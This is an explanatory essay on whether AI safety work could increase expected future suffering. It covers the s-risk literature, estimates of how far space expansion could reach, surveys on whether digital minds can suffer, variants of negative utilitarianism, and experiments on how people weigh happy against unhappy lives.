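# Suffering-focused ethics and whether AI safety work makes the future worse

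## The worry that AI safety work adds to future suffering

Suffering-focused ethics is the family of moral views that prioritize reducing suffering over creating happiness or other goods. Some people who hold these views care only about suffering, while others give it more weight than other things. Part of the research on artificial intelligence (AI) safety aims to keep advanced AI from wiping out humanity or taking control from it. If that research succeeds, humanity survives and may one day spread through space. A civilization that large could contain more suffering than Earth has seen in its whole history. Perhaps, then, both groups should regard successful safety work as harmful.

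How much research this worry touches depends on what counts as AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend a broad definition, on which a project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing and deploying AI systems. This includes work on biased algorithms, privacy and AI-assisted terrorism. They also show that researchers and institutions often use the term more narrowly, for catastrophic risks from future systems. The worry about suffering concerns the narrow sense, since making a hiring algorithm fairer has almost no effect on the odds that humanity survives. The narrow field includes theory about how advanced systems might acquire dangerous goals, tests of what current models can do, interpretability (tracing how a model's internal computations produce its output), scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise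 systems that know more than they do), and proposals for governing AI.

Much AI safety work tries to make AI aligned, which means that its goals match those its makers or humanity intend. Those goals need not be kind, so an AI that has the goals a cruel maker intends is still aligned. A misaligned AI pursues goals its makers did not intend. An AI takeover is an outcome in which misaligned AI controls the future in place of people, whether or not any people survive.

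### The argument and its missing premise

In the argument below, "expansion" means that an Earth-originating civilization or AI spreads through space and uses the matter and energy it reaches.

1. AI safety work makes human survival more likely.
2. A surviving civilization will probably expand.
3. Expansion will probably bring about more suffering than it prevents.
4. Preventing that suffering matters more than securing the happiness and other goods that expansion would also bring.
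5. So AI safety work does harm.

The worry is that safety work raises expected suffering, which is the total suffering across possible futures, with each weighted by its probability. This could be true even if a terrible future is unlikely.

AI safety work may raise the chance of human survival only slightly. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites a forecasting tournament whose participants put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. If that estimate is right, even perfect safety work could raise the chance of survival by only about three percentage points. The estimate doesn't include the risk of an AI takeover that leaves people alive but powerless. Even so, a three-point increase would matter a great deal if the stakes are as large as proponents of the argument suppose.

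However, the premises describe only what happens if people survive. The conclusion follows only if space would stay empty without safety work.

A little algebra shows how much hangs on this. Let *H* be the suffering in a future where people survive and expand, and *M* the suffering in a future where misaligned AI takes over. Suppose safety work moves a small probability *p* from AI takeover to human survival. Then

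change in expected suffering = *p* × (*H* − *M*).

Anyone who assumes that no suffering follows an AI takeover has set *M* to zero, which means safety work increases expected suffering. If *p* is 1% and *H* is 100 units, for example, it adds one unit. But if *M* is 150, the same work removes half a unit. The main reply to the worry is that a misaligned AI would probably expand too, because more matter and energy help with almost any goal. The question is then whether its expansion or humanity's would contain more suffering.

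### From one essay to a research field

The worry in this form goes back to Brian Tomasik, an American writer on reducing suffering. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2011) put the chance that space colonization by humans or their descendants would cause more suffering than it reduces at about 70%, without counting happiness. He published the essay in December 2011 and made major revisions up to October 2013.

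Tomasik's central reason is that life on a planet's surface captures only a tiny fraction of the energy its star radiates. A civilization that harvested much more of it could run orders of magnitude more intelligent computation than biology does now, and total suffering would rise unless suffering were exceedingly rare among those computations. He grants that colonists might also relieve suffering, for instance among wild animals on other planets, if there are any, but he thinks the ways they could increase it are at least as strong in most cases. The 70% is his own judgment, not the output of a model, and he gives about 30% to the opposite result.

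Tomasik recommended compromise with people who want a future in space, and did not conclude that people should obstruct safety work. He also considered a possibility missing from the simple version of the argument, in which an AI with a pointless goal, such as making paperclips, takes over from humanity. He thought that such an AI, if generally intelligent, would spread beyond the solar system and might create suffering along the way.

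The Foundational Research Institute, a Berlin group later renamed the Center on Long-Term Risk, took up the subject. Its *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) credits Tomasik with essentially coining the term "suffering risks". The essay compares preventing extinction to buying lottery tickets over possible futures. A few tickets carry something close to utopia and others carry unprecedented suffering, so the lottery looks worse the more weight a buyer gives to suffering. The essay recommends working to improve the possible futures and spending less effort on preventing extinction. It also names misaligned AI alongside humans as a possible colonizer, so the group that did most to spread the worry did not assume that the universe would stay empty without humans.

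In that essay the Center could still call itself the only organization with this as its main focus. The reading list in *s risk*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, EA Forum, includes a second group, the Center for Reducing Suffering, and a 2017 introduction to the subject by Tobias Baumann. The same entry records that in 2022 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, rated these risks a "potential highest priority area", meaning that closer study might move them to the top. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* says the research began only recently.

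The formal definition of a suffering risk, or s-risk, comes from *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017), by Sotala and Gloor, two of the Berlin group's researchers. They define it as the risk of an outcome that causes severe suffering in astronomical amounts, "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far".

This definition sets a threshold for the amount of suffering, but not for its proportion to happiness. The Center's 2016 essay gives the example of an event that creates 10^25 unhappy beings in a future that already holds 10^35 happy ones. This counts as an s-risk even though there is only one unhappy being for every ten billion happy ones. Sotala and Gloor distinguish such cases from a "net suffering outcome", in which, at some point in time, lives filled mostly with suffering outnumber lives filled mostly with happiness. In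 a "pan-generational" version, which is worse, the miserable lives are the majority among everyone who will ever live. They expect a classical utilitarian, who gives happiness and suffering equal weight, to tolerate the mildest kind of s-risk in exchange for a far larger amount of happiness, but to reject the pan-generational outcome under all circumstances. The worry about AI safety can therefore apply even to a mostly happy future with a small miserable minority, provided the population is very large.

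### How large the numbers could be

This worry depends mainly on two published figures. One is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate, cited by Sotala and Gloor, that a single star could support 10^25 minds. The other is the number of galaxies within reach.

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) estimated what expanding to other galaxies would require. They assumed that people will eventually be able to copy whatever nature already does, and that machines will be able to do any task people can do. A civilization could then dismantle Mercury and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors around the sun. This would take about 31 years, because each batch of collectors would power the mining for the next. The collected energy would then be used to launch probes at other galaxies. Each probe would carry a replicator, a machine that lands on a planet or asteroid and builds copies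 of itself from local material. Their preferred replicator design weighs 30 grams. As an upper bound, they also ran the calculations for a 500-ton replicator based on a 1980 engineering study.

| Launch speed (share of light speed) | Rocket used for braking | Galaxies within reach | Launch time, 30-gram replicators | Launch time, 500-ton replicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | fission | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
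| 80% | fusion | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| 99% | antimatter | 4.13 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

The launch times assume that the whole output of the swarm goes into the project. Nobody expects that, but a civilization that lasted a million years could pay the bill out of small change. (Sotala and Gloor cite this same paper for "tens of millions" of galaxies. Even the slowest probes reach more than that.)

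The Milky Way has about 2.5 × 10^11 stars. At 10^25 minds per star, one galaxy of this kind could hold 2.5 × 10^36 minds at a time. If one in a million of them suffered severely, the galaxy would contain 2.5 × 10^30 mind-years of severe suffering every year. Even if Earth's history had been much worse than it was, with 10^20 creatures (more than all the insects alive today) suffering severely at every moment for a billion years, the total would be 10^29 creature-years. The galaxy would exceed that in about two weeks.

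The conclusion holds even if the inputs are far off. If Bostrom's figure were a trillion times too high, the 116 million galaxies that the slowest probes can reach would still hold about 2.9 × 10^32 minds, assuming those galaxies resemble the Milky Way. If one in a million of those minds suffered, their total suffering would exceed that of Earth's history in roughly 350 years.

These figures describe only what a civilization could do. Armstrong and Sandberg assume one that strongly wants to colonize, then ask whether it could. Whether a real civilization would is much less clear, and there is some evidence against it. If expansion is this easy, civilizations in millions of other galaxies have had time to reach us, but none has visibly done so. Intelligent life may be extremely rare, in which case the absence of visitors isn't evidence about what humanity will do. Or something may regularly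 stop civilizations before they spread, which would make premise 2 doubtful.

Civilizations may be able to expand but choose not to. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026), a paper on why self-replicating probes have not filled the sky, cites the objection that any explanation requiring every civilization to make the same choice is highly dubious. A similar problem seems to arise within a single civilization. When a launch takes a few hours of energy, every faction with access to that energy has to hold back for as long as the civilization lasts. So it seems defensible to say that a civilization that survives long enough probably expands, though this claim rests on engineering sketches and a guess about motives.

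### Whether digital minds can suffer

Almost all the beings in these calculations would be digital minds, meaning computer-based systems that might have experiences, including suffering. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 10^25 biological people would need 10^27 watts, which is more than the sun's output of 3.8 × 10^26 watts. Bostrom's figure only works for minds that use less power than human bodies. Tomasik adds that making another planet habitable would take at least thousands of years, while he expects human-level digital intelligence, which wouldn't need a habitable planet, within a few hundred.

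If computers cannot have experiences, nearly all of the population counted in the calculation could not suffer. Only the people and animals on the planets that colonists settle could. Their suffering could still be a great deal, but it would be many orders of magnitude less.

Philosophers divide roughly into two camps over whether AI can be conscious. Those who accept substrate neutrality think that things can be conscious whatever they are made of, including silicon. Biological essentialists think that only living things can be conscious, perhaps because consciousness needs certain structures found in nervous systems, or a process such as metabolism. In *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions*, Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues (2024) lean towards substrate neutrality but judge that current AI systems are probably not conscious. They then compare four futures, according to whether advanced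 AI is conscious and whether society believes it is. They judge the worst to be the one where AI systems are conscious and people deny it, because people could then inflict suffering on an unprecedented scale and see no reason to stop.

No accepted test would settle the dispute, so the best available evidence on where it stands is informed opinion. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 researchers and forecasters in February and March 2025 about computer systems with subjective experience and a capacity for welfare at least roughly equal to a typical human's. The median probability was 90% that such minds are possible in principle and 73% that somebody will create them at some point. The median probability of their being created was 20% by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100.

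These numbers are probably too high. Caviola and Saad recruited partly through research groups that study digital minds, and they warn that people who find the idea plausible or important are likely overrepresented. They cite a larger and more representative survey by Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), which provides a partial check. In that survey, AI researchers and members of the American public both gave 2050 as the median year by which AI with subjective experience becomes 50% likely. The agreement is only somewhat reassuring, because members of the public have no special knowledge of consciousness and AI researchers may not have much more.

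A digital mind that is able to suffer may not suffer. Caviola and Saad's participants reached no consensus on whether the welfare of digital minds would be positive or negative overall, though they leaned slightly towards positive. Optimists expected developers to design minds for well-being, or the minds to modify themselves. Pessimists pointed to mistreatment, designers who ignore welfare, and suffering during training. The lean towards positive matters less to the present argument than it seems to, because a population with good lives on average can still contain an enormous amount of suffering. Participants also answered on the assumption that the first digital mind would be built using machine learning no later than 2040, so their answers are weak evidence about other galaxies in the distant future.

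Other experts have trouble even applying the usual measures of harm to AI systems. Saeri and colleagues asked 272 AI specialists in late 2025 to rate the severity of 24 risks, including risks to the welfare of AI systems. Their scale covered harms such as deaths, financial loss and damage to institutions, but had no category for harm to an AI, so the researchers told participants to adapt the column on human and civil rights. Many found this difficult, and several said their ratings reflected confusion about the framing. The study's main chart omits AI welfare.

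In an expected-value argument, digital suffering can matter even if digital minds are very unlikely to be able to suffer. In the example of a single galaxy where one mind in a million suffers, a 1% credence that digital minds can suffer at all cuts expected suffering by a factor of a hundred. The galaxy's expected suffering would then pass Earth's total in four years instead of two weeks. At a credence of one in a million, it would take about 40,000 years, which is still short compared with how long a civilization might run on starlight. Only a credence at or extremely near zero removes the problem, and a strict biological essentialist who claims such a credence has to be that sure of a contested theory of consciousness.

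Many people distrust reasoning of this kind, with some reason. If a tiny probability of a vast harm can outweigh everything else, anyone who describes a vast enough harm can dictate what others should do. This objection is strong when the probability is one in a million, but much weaker for the credences people actually report, which are far above the range where this problem arises, even after a heavy discount for selection effects.

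Doubt about whether digital minds can suffer also affects the size of the result more than its direction. Let *c* be the credence that they can, and let *H* and *M* now stand for the digital suffering in the human-led and misaligned-AI futures if they can. Leaving biological creatures aside, safety work changes expected suffering by *p* × *c* × (*H* − *M*). A lower *c* shrinks this result without changing its sign, because human-led and AI-led expansion would both rely on digital minds. The sign could change if one side's machines were more likely to be conscious than the other's. Tomasik raises this possibility when comparing humanity's descendants with aliens, on the grounds that people would tend to simulate minds close to their own, and those simulations are the most likely to feel something. If the same holds when the rival is a misaligned AI, then *c* is higher for the human-led future,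 which somewhat supports the original worry.

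## How much weight suffering gets against happiness

The argument that AI safety work does harm by adding to future suffering depends partly on the moral premise that preventing the suffering in a large future matters more than securing its happiness. People who accept this premise disagree about how much more it matters. Some would give up any amount of happiness to prevent one case of agony. Others think only that a unit of suffering should count for as much as two or ten units of happiness.

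People who give suffering different weights against happiness would rank three imaginary futures differently. The first is an empty universe. The second is a utopia where a huge population is happy and nobody suffers. The third has as many people as the utopia, but 99% are happy and 1% suffer greatly. In a galaxy of 2.5 × 10^36 minds, that 1% would be 2.5 × 10^34 minds.

On the total view, an outcome is as good as its happiness minus its suffering. If the suffering in the mixed future is as intense as the happiness, every hundred people contribute 99 units of happiness and 1 of suffering, for a net of 98. The mixed future is then slightly worse than the utopia and far better than nothing. If its population were 3% larger than the utopia's, it would be better than the utopia too.

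### The main suffering-focused views

Much of the debate concerns negative utilitarianism, a family of views on which reducing suffering takes priority over increasing happiness. The most extreme version, absolute negative utilitarianism, counts only suffering. On this view, the utopia is no better than emptiness, because neither contains suffering, and the mixed future is far worse than both.

Lexical negative utilitarianism counts happiness only to break ties between outcomes with equal suffering. (The name comes from dictionaries, which order words by their second letter only when the first letters match.) On this view, the utopia is better than emptiness, but the mixed future is still worse, and would be even if its only suffering were one mild headache.

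Lexical threshold negative utilitarianism avoids the headache result. It holds that no amount of happiness can outweigh suffering past a certain threshold, but enough happiness can outweigh anything milder. *Negative utilitarianism*, an entry on the EA Forum, therefore treats it as a hybrid. On this view, the mixed future is worse than emptiness if anyone in it suffers past the threshold. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, defines the threshold by whole lives, so that adding even one sufficiently tortured life makes the world worse, however many good lives come with it. He points out that someone could set the threshold so low that perhaps nobody will ever live such a life, in which case the view might make little difference in practice.

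Under weak negative utilitarianism, enough happiness can make up for any suffering, however severe, but it takes more than an equal amount. Whether a future containing both is better than an empty one depends on how much more happiness is needed.

Some people give suffering priority without being utilitarians. A pluralist may hold that knowledge, justice or beauty matter alongside welfare, but that extreme suffering has a special importance the other values lack. On this view, the utopia is clearly better than emptiness. If extreme suffering takes absolute priority, the mixed future is worse than emptiness. If it only gets a heavy weight, a pluralist has to weigh the misery of the 1% against everything the other 99% enjoy and achieve.

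According to the procreation asymmetry, which concerns only new lives, adding a person with a happy life makes the world neither better nor worse, but adding a person with a miserable life makes it worse. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) explains that one argument for this view starts from the idea that an outcome can be better or worse only if it is better or worse for someone. A defender then has to say that coming into existence can make a person worse off but cannot make them better off. On a strict reading, the utopia and the empty future are equally good, and the mixed future is worst because its happy lives do nothing to offset the miserable ones. Some philosophers who are sympathetic to the asymmetry dispute the claim that happy lives cannot offset miserable ones.

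The asymmetry is easy to confuse with absolute negative utilitarianism, but the two differ on adding a happy life with a few toothaches. This is neutral under the asymmetry but bad under absolute negative utilitarianism, which counts only the suffering. The asymmetry also faces a problem if "neutral" means that adding a happy person leaves the world exactly as good as before. Adding a woman with a good life would then be exactly as good as adding her with a wonderful life, though the wonderful life is surely better. Defenders can answer that "neutral" doesn't mean "exactly as good", but then they need to explain what it does mean.

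| View | Utopia compared with emptiness | Mixed future compared with emptiness |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | better | better |
| Weak negative utilitarianism | better | depends on the exchange rate |
| Lexical threshold | better | worse if anyone's suffering passes the threshold |
| Lexical | better | worse |
| Absolute | equal | worse |
| Procreation asymmetry (strict) | neither better nor worse | worse |
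| Pluralist | better | depends on how strong the priority is |

### Where an exchange rate tips the balance

Let extreme suffering count *k* times as much as equally intense happiness. For every hundred people in the mixed future,

value = 99 − *k*.

The mixed future is better than an empty universe when *k* is below 99 and worse when it is above. If a share *s* of the population suffers, the tipping point is (1 − *s*)/*s*, which is 9 if one person in ten suffers, 999 for one in a thousand, and 999,999 for one in a million. Even someone who held the seemingly extreme weight of 1,000 would think a galaxy with one sufferer per million minds was overwhelmingly good, although it would contain suffering on the scale of an s-risk.

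*Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization*, an essay on surveying people's moral views, defines two ratios. A person's N-ratio is how much good they think it takes to make up for one unit of bad. Their E-ratio is how much bad they expect for each unit of good. The future is bad in expectation when N times E is greater than 1. People can therefore disagree about whether a large future is desirable even if they share the same values or the same forecasts.

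Lukas Gloor, who helped write the 2017 definition of s-risks, calls a view "downside-focused" if, given the facts, it mainly recommends preventing bad outcomes. His best guess was that a view qualifies if it makes reducing extreme suffering very roughly 100 times as important as creating the best possible happiness. He also mentioned 1,000 times, to be on the safe side.

The 99 in the example is close to Gloor's 100 only by coincidence, so it doesn't support his figure. The 99 follows from stipulating that 1% of people suffer, while Gloor's figure comes from his own judgment of how the future will go. The two numbers also apply to different questions. Someone with a weight of 50 would consider the mixed future good on balance, but might still find that an hour of work does more good by reducing suffering than by adding happiness. That person would be downside-focused in practice without disfavoring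 a large future.

Small chances of very bad futures can greatly lower the cut-off. Suppose there is a 90% chance of a future in which one person in 10,000 suffers and a 10% chance of an equally populous one in which three in ten do. The expected good is about 0.97 per person and the expected bad about 0.03, so suffering would have to count around 32 times as much as happiness to outweigh it. Without the bad scenario, the cut-off would be 9,999. Anyone who puts it at 100 is therefore assuming something, perhaps unknowingly, about how likely the worst futures are.

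The other difficulty is the choice of units. Suppose a minute of torture feels 50 times as intense as a minute of ordinary pleasure. One person counts minutes and gives torture a weight of 100. Another counts intensity and gives suffering a weight of 2. They will agree about every case, though the first sounds fanatical and the second moderate. Gloor says there seems to be no uniquely correct way to measure happiness and suffering, so anyone who gives such a ratio needs to say what it compares. He thinks the most important comparison for the far future is between the best and worst experiences that advanced technology could produce, neither of which anyone has had.

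Evolution gives some reason to expect that the extremes of pleasure and pain possible for engineered minds would be more evenly matched than those humans experience. An animal that could give itself endless pleasure would stop looking for food, while hardly any animal would choose endless pain, so there was more selection pressure to limit pleasure. If so, the gap between torture and joy in human life is partly due to human biology, and engineered minds might not share it. Someone who still thinks creating bliss is less urgent than preventing agony holds a moral view that better engineering won't change.

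### The Very Repugnant Conclusion

The total view also has a problem with large populations. For any population of at least ten billion people with excellent lives, it favors some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living. The philosopher Derek Parfit pointed this out and called it the Repugnant Conclusion. In *The very repugnant conclusion*, Arrhenius (2003) considers a variant that includes misery and argues that this variant is worse.

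Suppose one world has ten billion people, each with a welfare of +100, for a total of 10^12. A second world has 100 billion people in torment at −100, who together contribute −10^13, and an enormous crowd at +1. If the crowd is larger than 11 trillion, the second world has the higher total. On the total view it is then the better world, even though it has ten people in torment for every person in the first, and nobody in it has more than a barely good life.

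Anthony DiGiovanni, who defends strongly suffering-focused views, summarizes the objection in his Perfection Dominance Principle, which compares two worlds. In the first, nobody experiences anything bad and everybody's life is as good as you like. The second contains any number of beings who experience nothing but terrible suffering, perhaps alongside other beings. The principle holds that the first world is never worse than the second. DiGiovanni finds this highly plausible, but the total view violates it. He adds that replacing the other beings' happiness with knowledge, virtue or beauty doesn't make the suffering any easier to accept.

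The argument also applies to weak negative utilitarianism. If suffering counts 100 times as much as happiness, the outcome with the crowd is still better once the crowd exceeds about 1,001 trillion people. So anyone troubled by the Very Repugnant Conclusion has a reason to adopt a lexical view rather than an exchange rate.

A defender of the total view can reply that nobody can intuitively grasp 11 trillion lives. Judging the case fairly would require caring about each of those small goods separately and then adding them up, which people are bad at. The defender can also point to Arrhenius's impossibility theorem. He argues that no theory for ranking populations can avoid the Very Repugnant Conclusion and also satisfy four other conditions, each of which looks reasonable. Rejecting the total view to avoid that conclusion therefore means giving up at least one of those conditions. DiGiovanni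 acknowledges this, and says that suffering-focused views conflict with a condition from a related theorem. Roughly, that condition rules out sacrificing a great deal of happiness for very many people to secure a small gain for one person who is badly off. He concludes that people should be very uncertain between the two sides, which seems about right, since the theorem is a reason not to be fully confident in any theory, including his.

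Adding up suffering also creates a problem for absolute negative utilitarianism. If only total suffering counts, enough pinpricks are worse than a world of torture. An intensity threshold avoids this result, because no number of pinpricks then adds up to one case of agony.

### Deriving a threshold

The Very Repugnant Conclusion is an argument against the total view, but it doesn't by itself establish a threshold. Mogensen shows how to derive one from two main premises that many people who have never considered negative utilitarianism would accept.

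1. Some population of tortured lives is worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living.
2. However many good lives are added to the world, adding enough lives that are not worth living makes the overall change bad. This holds even if the bad lives are only slightly bad.

He also assumes that any two populations are comparable, that "at least as good as" is transitive, and that people unaffected by a choice make no difference to which option is better.

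The first step extends a claim about many tortured lives to a single one. Suppose a million tortured lives are worse than any number of slightly bad lives. If a single tortured life were no worse than some number of slightly bad ones, say 1,000, then a million tortured lives would be no worse than a billion slightly bad ones, which contradicts the supposition. So a single tortured life must also be worse than any number of slightly bad lives.

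By premise 2, adding any number of wonderful lives makes the world worse if enough slightly bad lives are added with them. One tortured life is worse than all those slightly bad lives together. So adding the wonderful lives with one tortured life also makes the world worse, which is the lexical threshold view.

Mogensen does not endorse the conclusion and is mainly interested in what we would have to accept to avoid it. Giving up comparability helps little, because there is still some number of tortured lives, perhaps more than one, that no amount of happiness can outweigh. A future with 10^34 sufferers could easily exceed that number. Someone who rejects premise 2 can say that some lives are good enough to justify any number of slightly bad lives. The total view avoids the conclusion by rejecting premise 1, which means accepting that enough slightly disappointing lives are worse than ten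 billion lives of unbroken agony. Many people find that as hard to believe as the Very Repugnant Conclusion.

### Objections to thresholds

Pain seems to come in degrees with no natural break. *Against negative utilitarianism*, a post on the EA Forum, gives the example of scalding water that is made slightly cooler each time, until the pain it causes goes from agony to a slight inconvenience. If no number of slight inconveniences can be as bad as a scalding, then somewhere along the way there must be two pains that feel almost identical, even though no number of the milder ones is as bad as one of the stronger. It is hard to see what could justify drawing the line between them at 61 degrees rather than 60.

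Toby Ord wrote the best-known essay against negative utilitarianism. In a reply, Knutsson (2016) complains that Ord makes strong claims without caveats or references to published work that disputes them. Knutsson also suggests that Ord's discussion of thresholds may have missed views on which extra happiness is worth less and less as the amount grows. Suppose the value of happiness approaches 1,000 but never reaches it. Enough happiness can then outweigh suffering with a badness of 999, but no amount can outweigh suffering with a badness of 1,001, even though badness increases smoothly between the two.

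That answer works for trades between happiness and suffering, but it oddly makes the value a new happy person adds depend on how many happy people exist elsewhere, including people long dead or in other galaxies. Parfit objected to this feature of other theories, arguing that research into ancient Egypt can't be relevant to whether someone should have a child today. The ceiling also fails to explain why pinpricks never add up to torture, the other result a threshold was supposed to guarantee.

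DiGiovanni instead points out that the reasoning by small steps has the same structure as an argument about risk. In that argument, someone repeatedly accepts a slightly lower chance of a much larger prize, until they have swapped a near-certain good life for almost no chance of an astronomically good one. Most people refuse to go that far, even though they can't name the step at which they should have stopped. So an argument by small steps can reach an absurd conclusion even when no single step is obviously wrong. This seems to weaken the scalding-water objection considerably, but not to answer it fully.

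Critics also appeal to the trades people make in their own lives. People go through childbirth, surgery and military training for what comes afterwards, and many say it was worth it. Defenders reply that a person who takes on pain for a later reward gets the reward, whereas in the mixed future the 1% suffer and other people are happy. They add that the later good is often partly relief from something worse, as with surgery. One proposal sets the threshold at the point where a sufferer would no longer agree to go on in exchange for anything. Ordinary trades fall below it almost by definition, because people accept them. The disagreement then becomes whether to trust a person's judgment during the suffering or afterwards, since someone may beg for an ordeal to stop and be glad a year later that it didn't.

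Risk makes this objection harder to answer. A drive to a concert carries a tiny chance of burning to death in a crash. If no concert could outweigh that death, and any increase in its probability is decisive, then nobody should drive for fun. Mogensen notes that Michael Huemer raises a problem of this kind for lexical theories in general, and other philosophers have proposed ways to adapt such theories to risk. The obvious one is to ignore very small probabilities. This may work for a single drive, but over billions of drives somebody will almost certainly die this way, and a rule that permits each drive does not prevent that.

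Finally, critics blame the appeal of thresholds on scope neglect, the tendency to ignore the size of a quantity when judging its importance. In one experiment that Caviola and colleagues cite, people were willing to pay about the same to help 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. Someone who says that no amount of happiness could make up for one life of torture may be picturing only a large crowd of happy people, because nobody can picture more. But scope neglect also affects judgments about 10^34 sufferers, and DiGiovanni lists biases that push the other way. For example, creatures that thought life not worth its pains would have left few descendants, and people find it unpleasant to believe that their parents did harm by having children. I don't think either side can win by debunking the other's intuitions, since both can offer plausible explanations of why the other is biased.

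Critics also say that lexical views make the end of the world look desirable, but a ranking of outcomes doesn't by itself determine what people are morally permitted to do.

### How ordinary people weigh happy and unhappy lives

Both sides rely on intuition, so evidence about people's intuitions is useful. Caviola and colleagues ran nine experiments with 5,776 participants recruited in the United States through online survey platforms.

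In one experiment, 474 people imagined a world in which everyone is either extremely happy, with feelings like falling in love, or extremely unhappy, with feelings like being tortured. They stated what percentage would have to be happy for the world to be better than no world. The average answer was about 76%. Other participants imagined that everybody alternates between the two states, and they wanted life to be happy about 75% of the time. People apparently did not distinguish between suffering offset by happiness in the same life and suffering offset only by other people's happiness. This counts against the reply that trade-offs within a life are special, at least if the reply is meant to describe common sense.

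A ratio of 76 to 24 implies an exchange rate of about 3, far below Gloor's 100. But torture may be more intense than falling in love, so the researchers ran a version with 278 people in which the happiness and suffering were mild and equally intense, and everyone concerned would regard an hour of each as neutral overall. The average answer fell to about 62% for populations and 60% for single lives, or roughly 1.5 to 1. The most common answer was 51%, which is what the total view implies. On average, participants gave suffering a little extra weight, but the 37% who answered 50% or 51% gave it essentially no extra weight.

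Another experiment, with 356 people, gives a reason not to treat these answers as real exchange rates. It used a scale from −100 to +100, where a very mild feeling is 1 point from neutral.

| Happy people | Unhappy people | Average share who must be happy | Share at which the total view breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| extremely happy | extremely unhappy | 72% | 50% |
| mildly happy | mildly unhappy | 65% | 50% |
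| extremely happy | mildly unhappy | 62% | about 1% |
| mildly happy | extremely unhappy | 82% | about 99% |

The last column assumes that "mild" means 1 point and "extreme" means 100. If so, the answers in the third row imply that a unit of suffering counts about 160 times as much as a unit of happiness, and those in the fourth row imply about a twentieth as much. Participants' answers varied with intensity, but far less than in proportion to the scale. They seem to have started from something like "a clear majority should be happy" and adjusted a little.

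In preliminary studies by Caviola and colleagues, people also demanded more happiness when asked whether they would push a button to create such a world than when they only judged its value. In one pilot with 172 participants, the median answer was that it would take 1,000 generally happy people to justify creating 10 who generally suffer, the same 100 to 1 ratio as Gloor's cut-off. An older pilot by the psychologists Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman, with just 14 participants, found something close to a lexical view. When asked how many people would have to receive a minute of intense pleasure to justify giving one person a minute of intense pain, all but one participant said that no number would be enough.

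People may hold actions to a stricter standard than outcomes. Mogensen makes a similar point about Ursula K. Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", in which a whole city's happiness depends on the misery of one locked-up child. He thinks readers who side with the people who leave are reacting to the wrong done to the child, though they often interpret their reaction as a belief that no happiness could outweigh such suffering. His own reaction goes away when he imagines that the child lives in a distant country and that her only connection to the city's happiness is that rescuing her would destroy it. The philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld says his reaction to a similar case remains. If Mogensen is right about most people, the story is evidence against using someone as a means, and much weaker evidence about how to rank futures.

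These experiments found little support for the procreation asymmetry. In one, 157 participants imagined a world of a million people with neutral lives and rated how adding one person would change it. They thought an extremely happy person would make the world better (5.06 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means no change) and an extremely unhappy person would make it worse (3.08). The two ratings were about equally far from 4. A second experiment with 369 people found the same for an empty world and for a world of ten billion. The economist Dean Spears had earlier asked people about a couple deciding whether to have a child. Nearly 75% said both the child's possible happiness and its possible suffering were morally relevant, and only 15% said the suffering alone was.

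A commenter on *The psychology of population ethics*, an EA Forum discussion of the research, doubts that participants answered the intended question. People asked about a new life tend to think about its effects on parents and society, so they may call a happy child good for reasons unrelated to the child. This criticism is fair for many such questions, but it applies less to the empty-world scenario, which has no parents or society and where participants gave their strongest ratings in both directions.

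In the experiment most relevant to a future spread across galaxies, 789 people compared civilizations that differed tenfold in size. They preferred a civilization of 10,000 happy people to one of 1,000, but slightly preferred one billion happy people to ten billion. When the people in the civilizations were unhappy, participants always preferred the smaller one, and more strongly as the numbers rose. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* argues from findings like these that the public's views, on average, favor giving priority to preventing futures with large numbers of miserable beings.

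A dislike of crowds probably explains part of the pattern. Participants also rated larger civilizations lower when everyone's life was neutral, and several mentioned overcrowding even though the instructions ruled it out. Subtracting the ratings for neutral civilizations crudely corrects for this. Unhappiness then moves the ratings by 1.6 points at the smallest size and 1.2 at the largest, while happiness moves them by 0.5 and 0.2. Concern about unhappy populations no longer grows with their size, but unhappiness still matters three to five times as much as happiness, which supports a weaker form of the Center's conclusion.

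Some of the other answers are hard to defend on any theory. In one experiment, 482 participants compared a population of 1,000 people at −100 with one that contained the same 1,000 people and another 1,000 at −90. They tended to prefer the larger population, apparently because its average was better. But when asked in general terms whether it is good to add unhappy people who are less unhappy than average, they said it was bad. People who give both answers have not worked out a theory of population ethics, so it would be a mistake to choose a theory because it fits their responses.

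The surveys are more useful for testing philosophers' claims about common sense. Philosophers have generally treated it as intuitive that creating a happy person is morally neutral, but most of these participants disagreed. Participants also gave suffering somewhat more weight than happiness when judging whole populations, which challenges the view that equal weighting is the obvious default. The evidence on lexical views is weaker, because the clearest result comes from 14 people who were deciding whether to press a button.

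## If humans die out and no AI replaces them

An engineered pandemic, a nuclear war or a large asteroid could kill everyone and leave no machine successor. Technology would stop, and perhaps nothing from Earth would ever spread through space. The worry that preventing extinction adds to future suffering is strongest in this case. If people survive and expand, the future contains *H* units of suffering. If they die out and nothing replaces them, only Earth's animals remain to suffer and the total falls almost to zero, so preventing the extinction adds nearly all of *H*.

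This reasoning also counts against vaccine stockpiles, nuclear arms control and asteroid tracking, to the extent that they prevent extinction. It counts more against them than against most AI safety work, because a misaligned AI would probably expand too. People on both sides of the debate treat AI alignment as an exception. Gloor calls work against extinction risk unpromising for downside-focused views, but exempts AI alignment. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, construct the moral outlook most skeptical of preventing extinction and conclude that even this outlook probably favors preventing misaligned AI from causing extinction.

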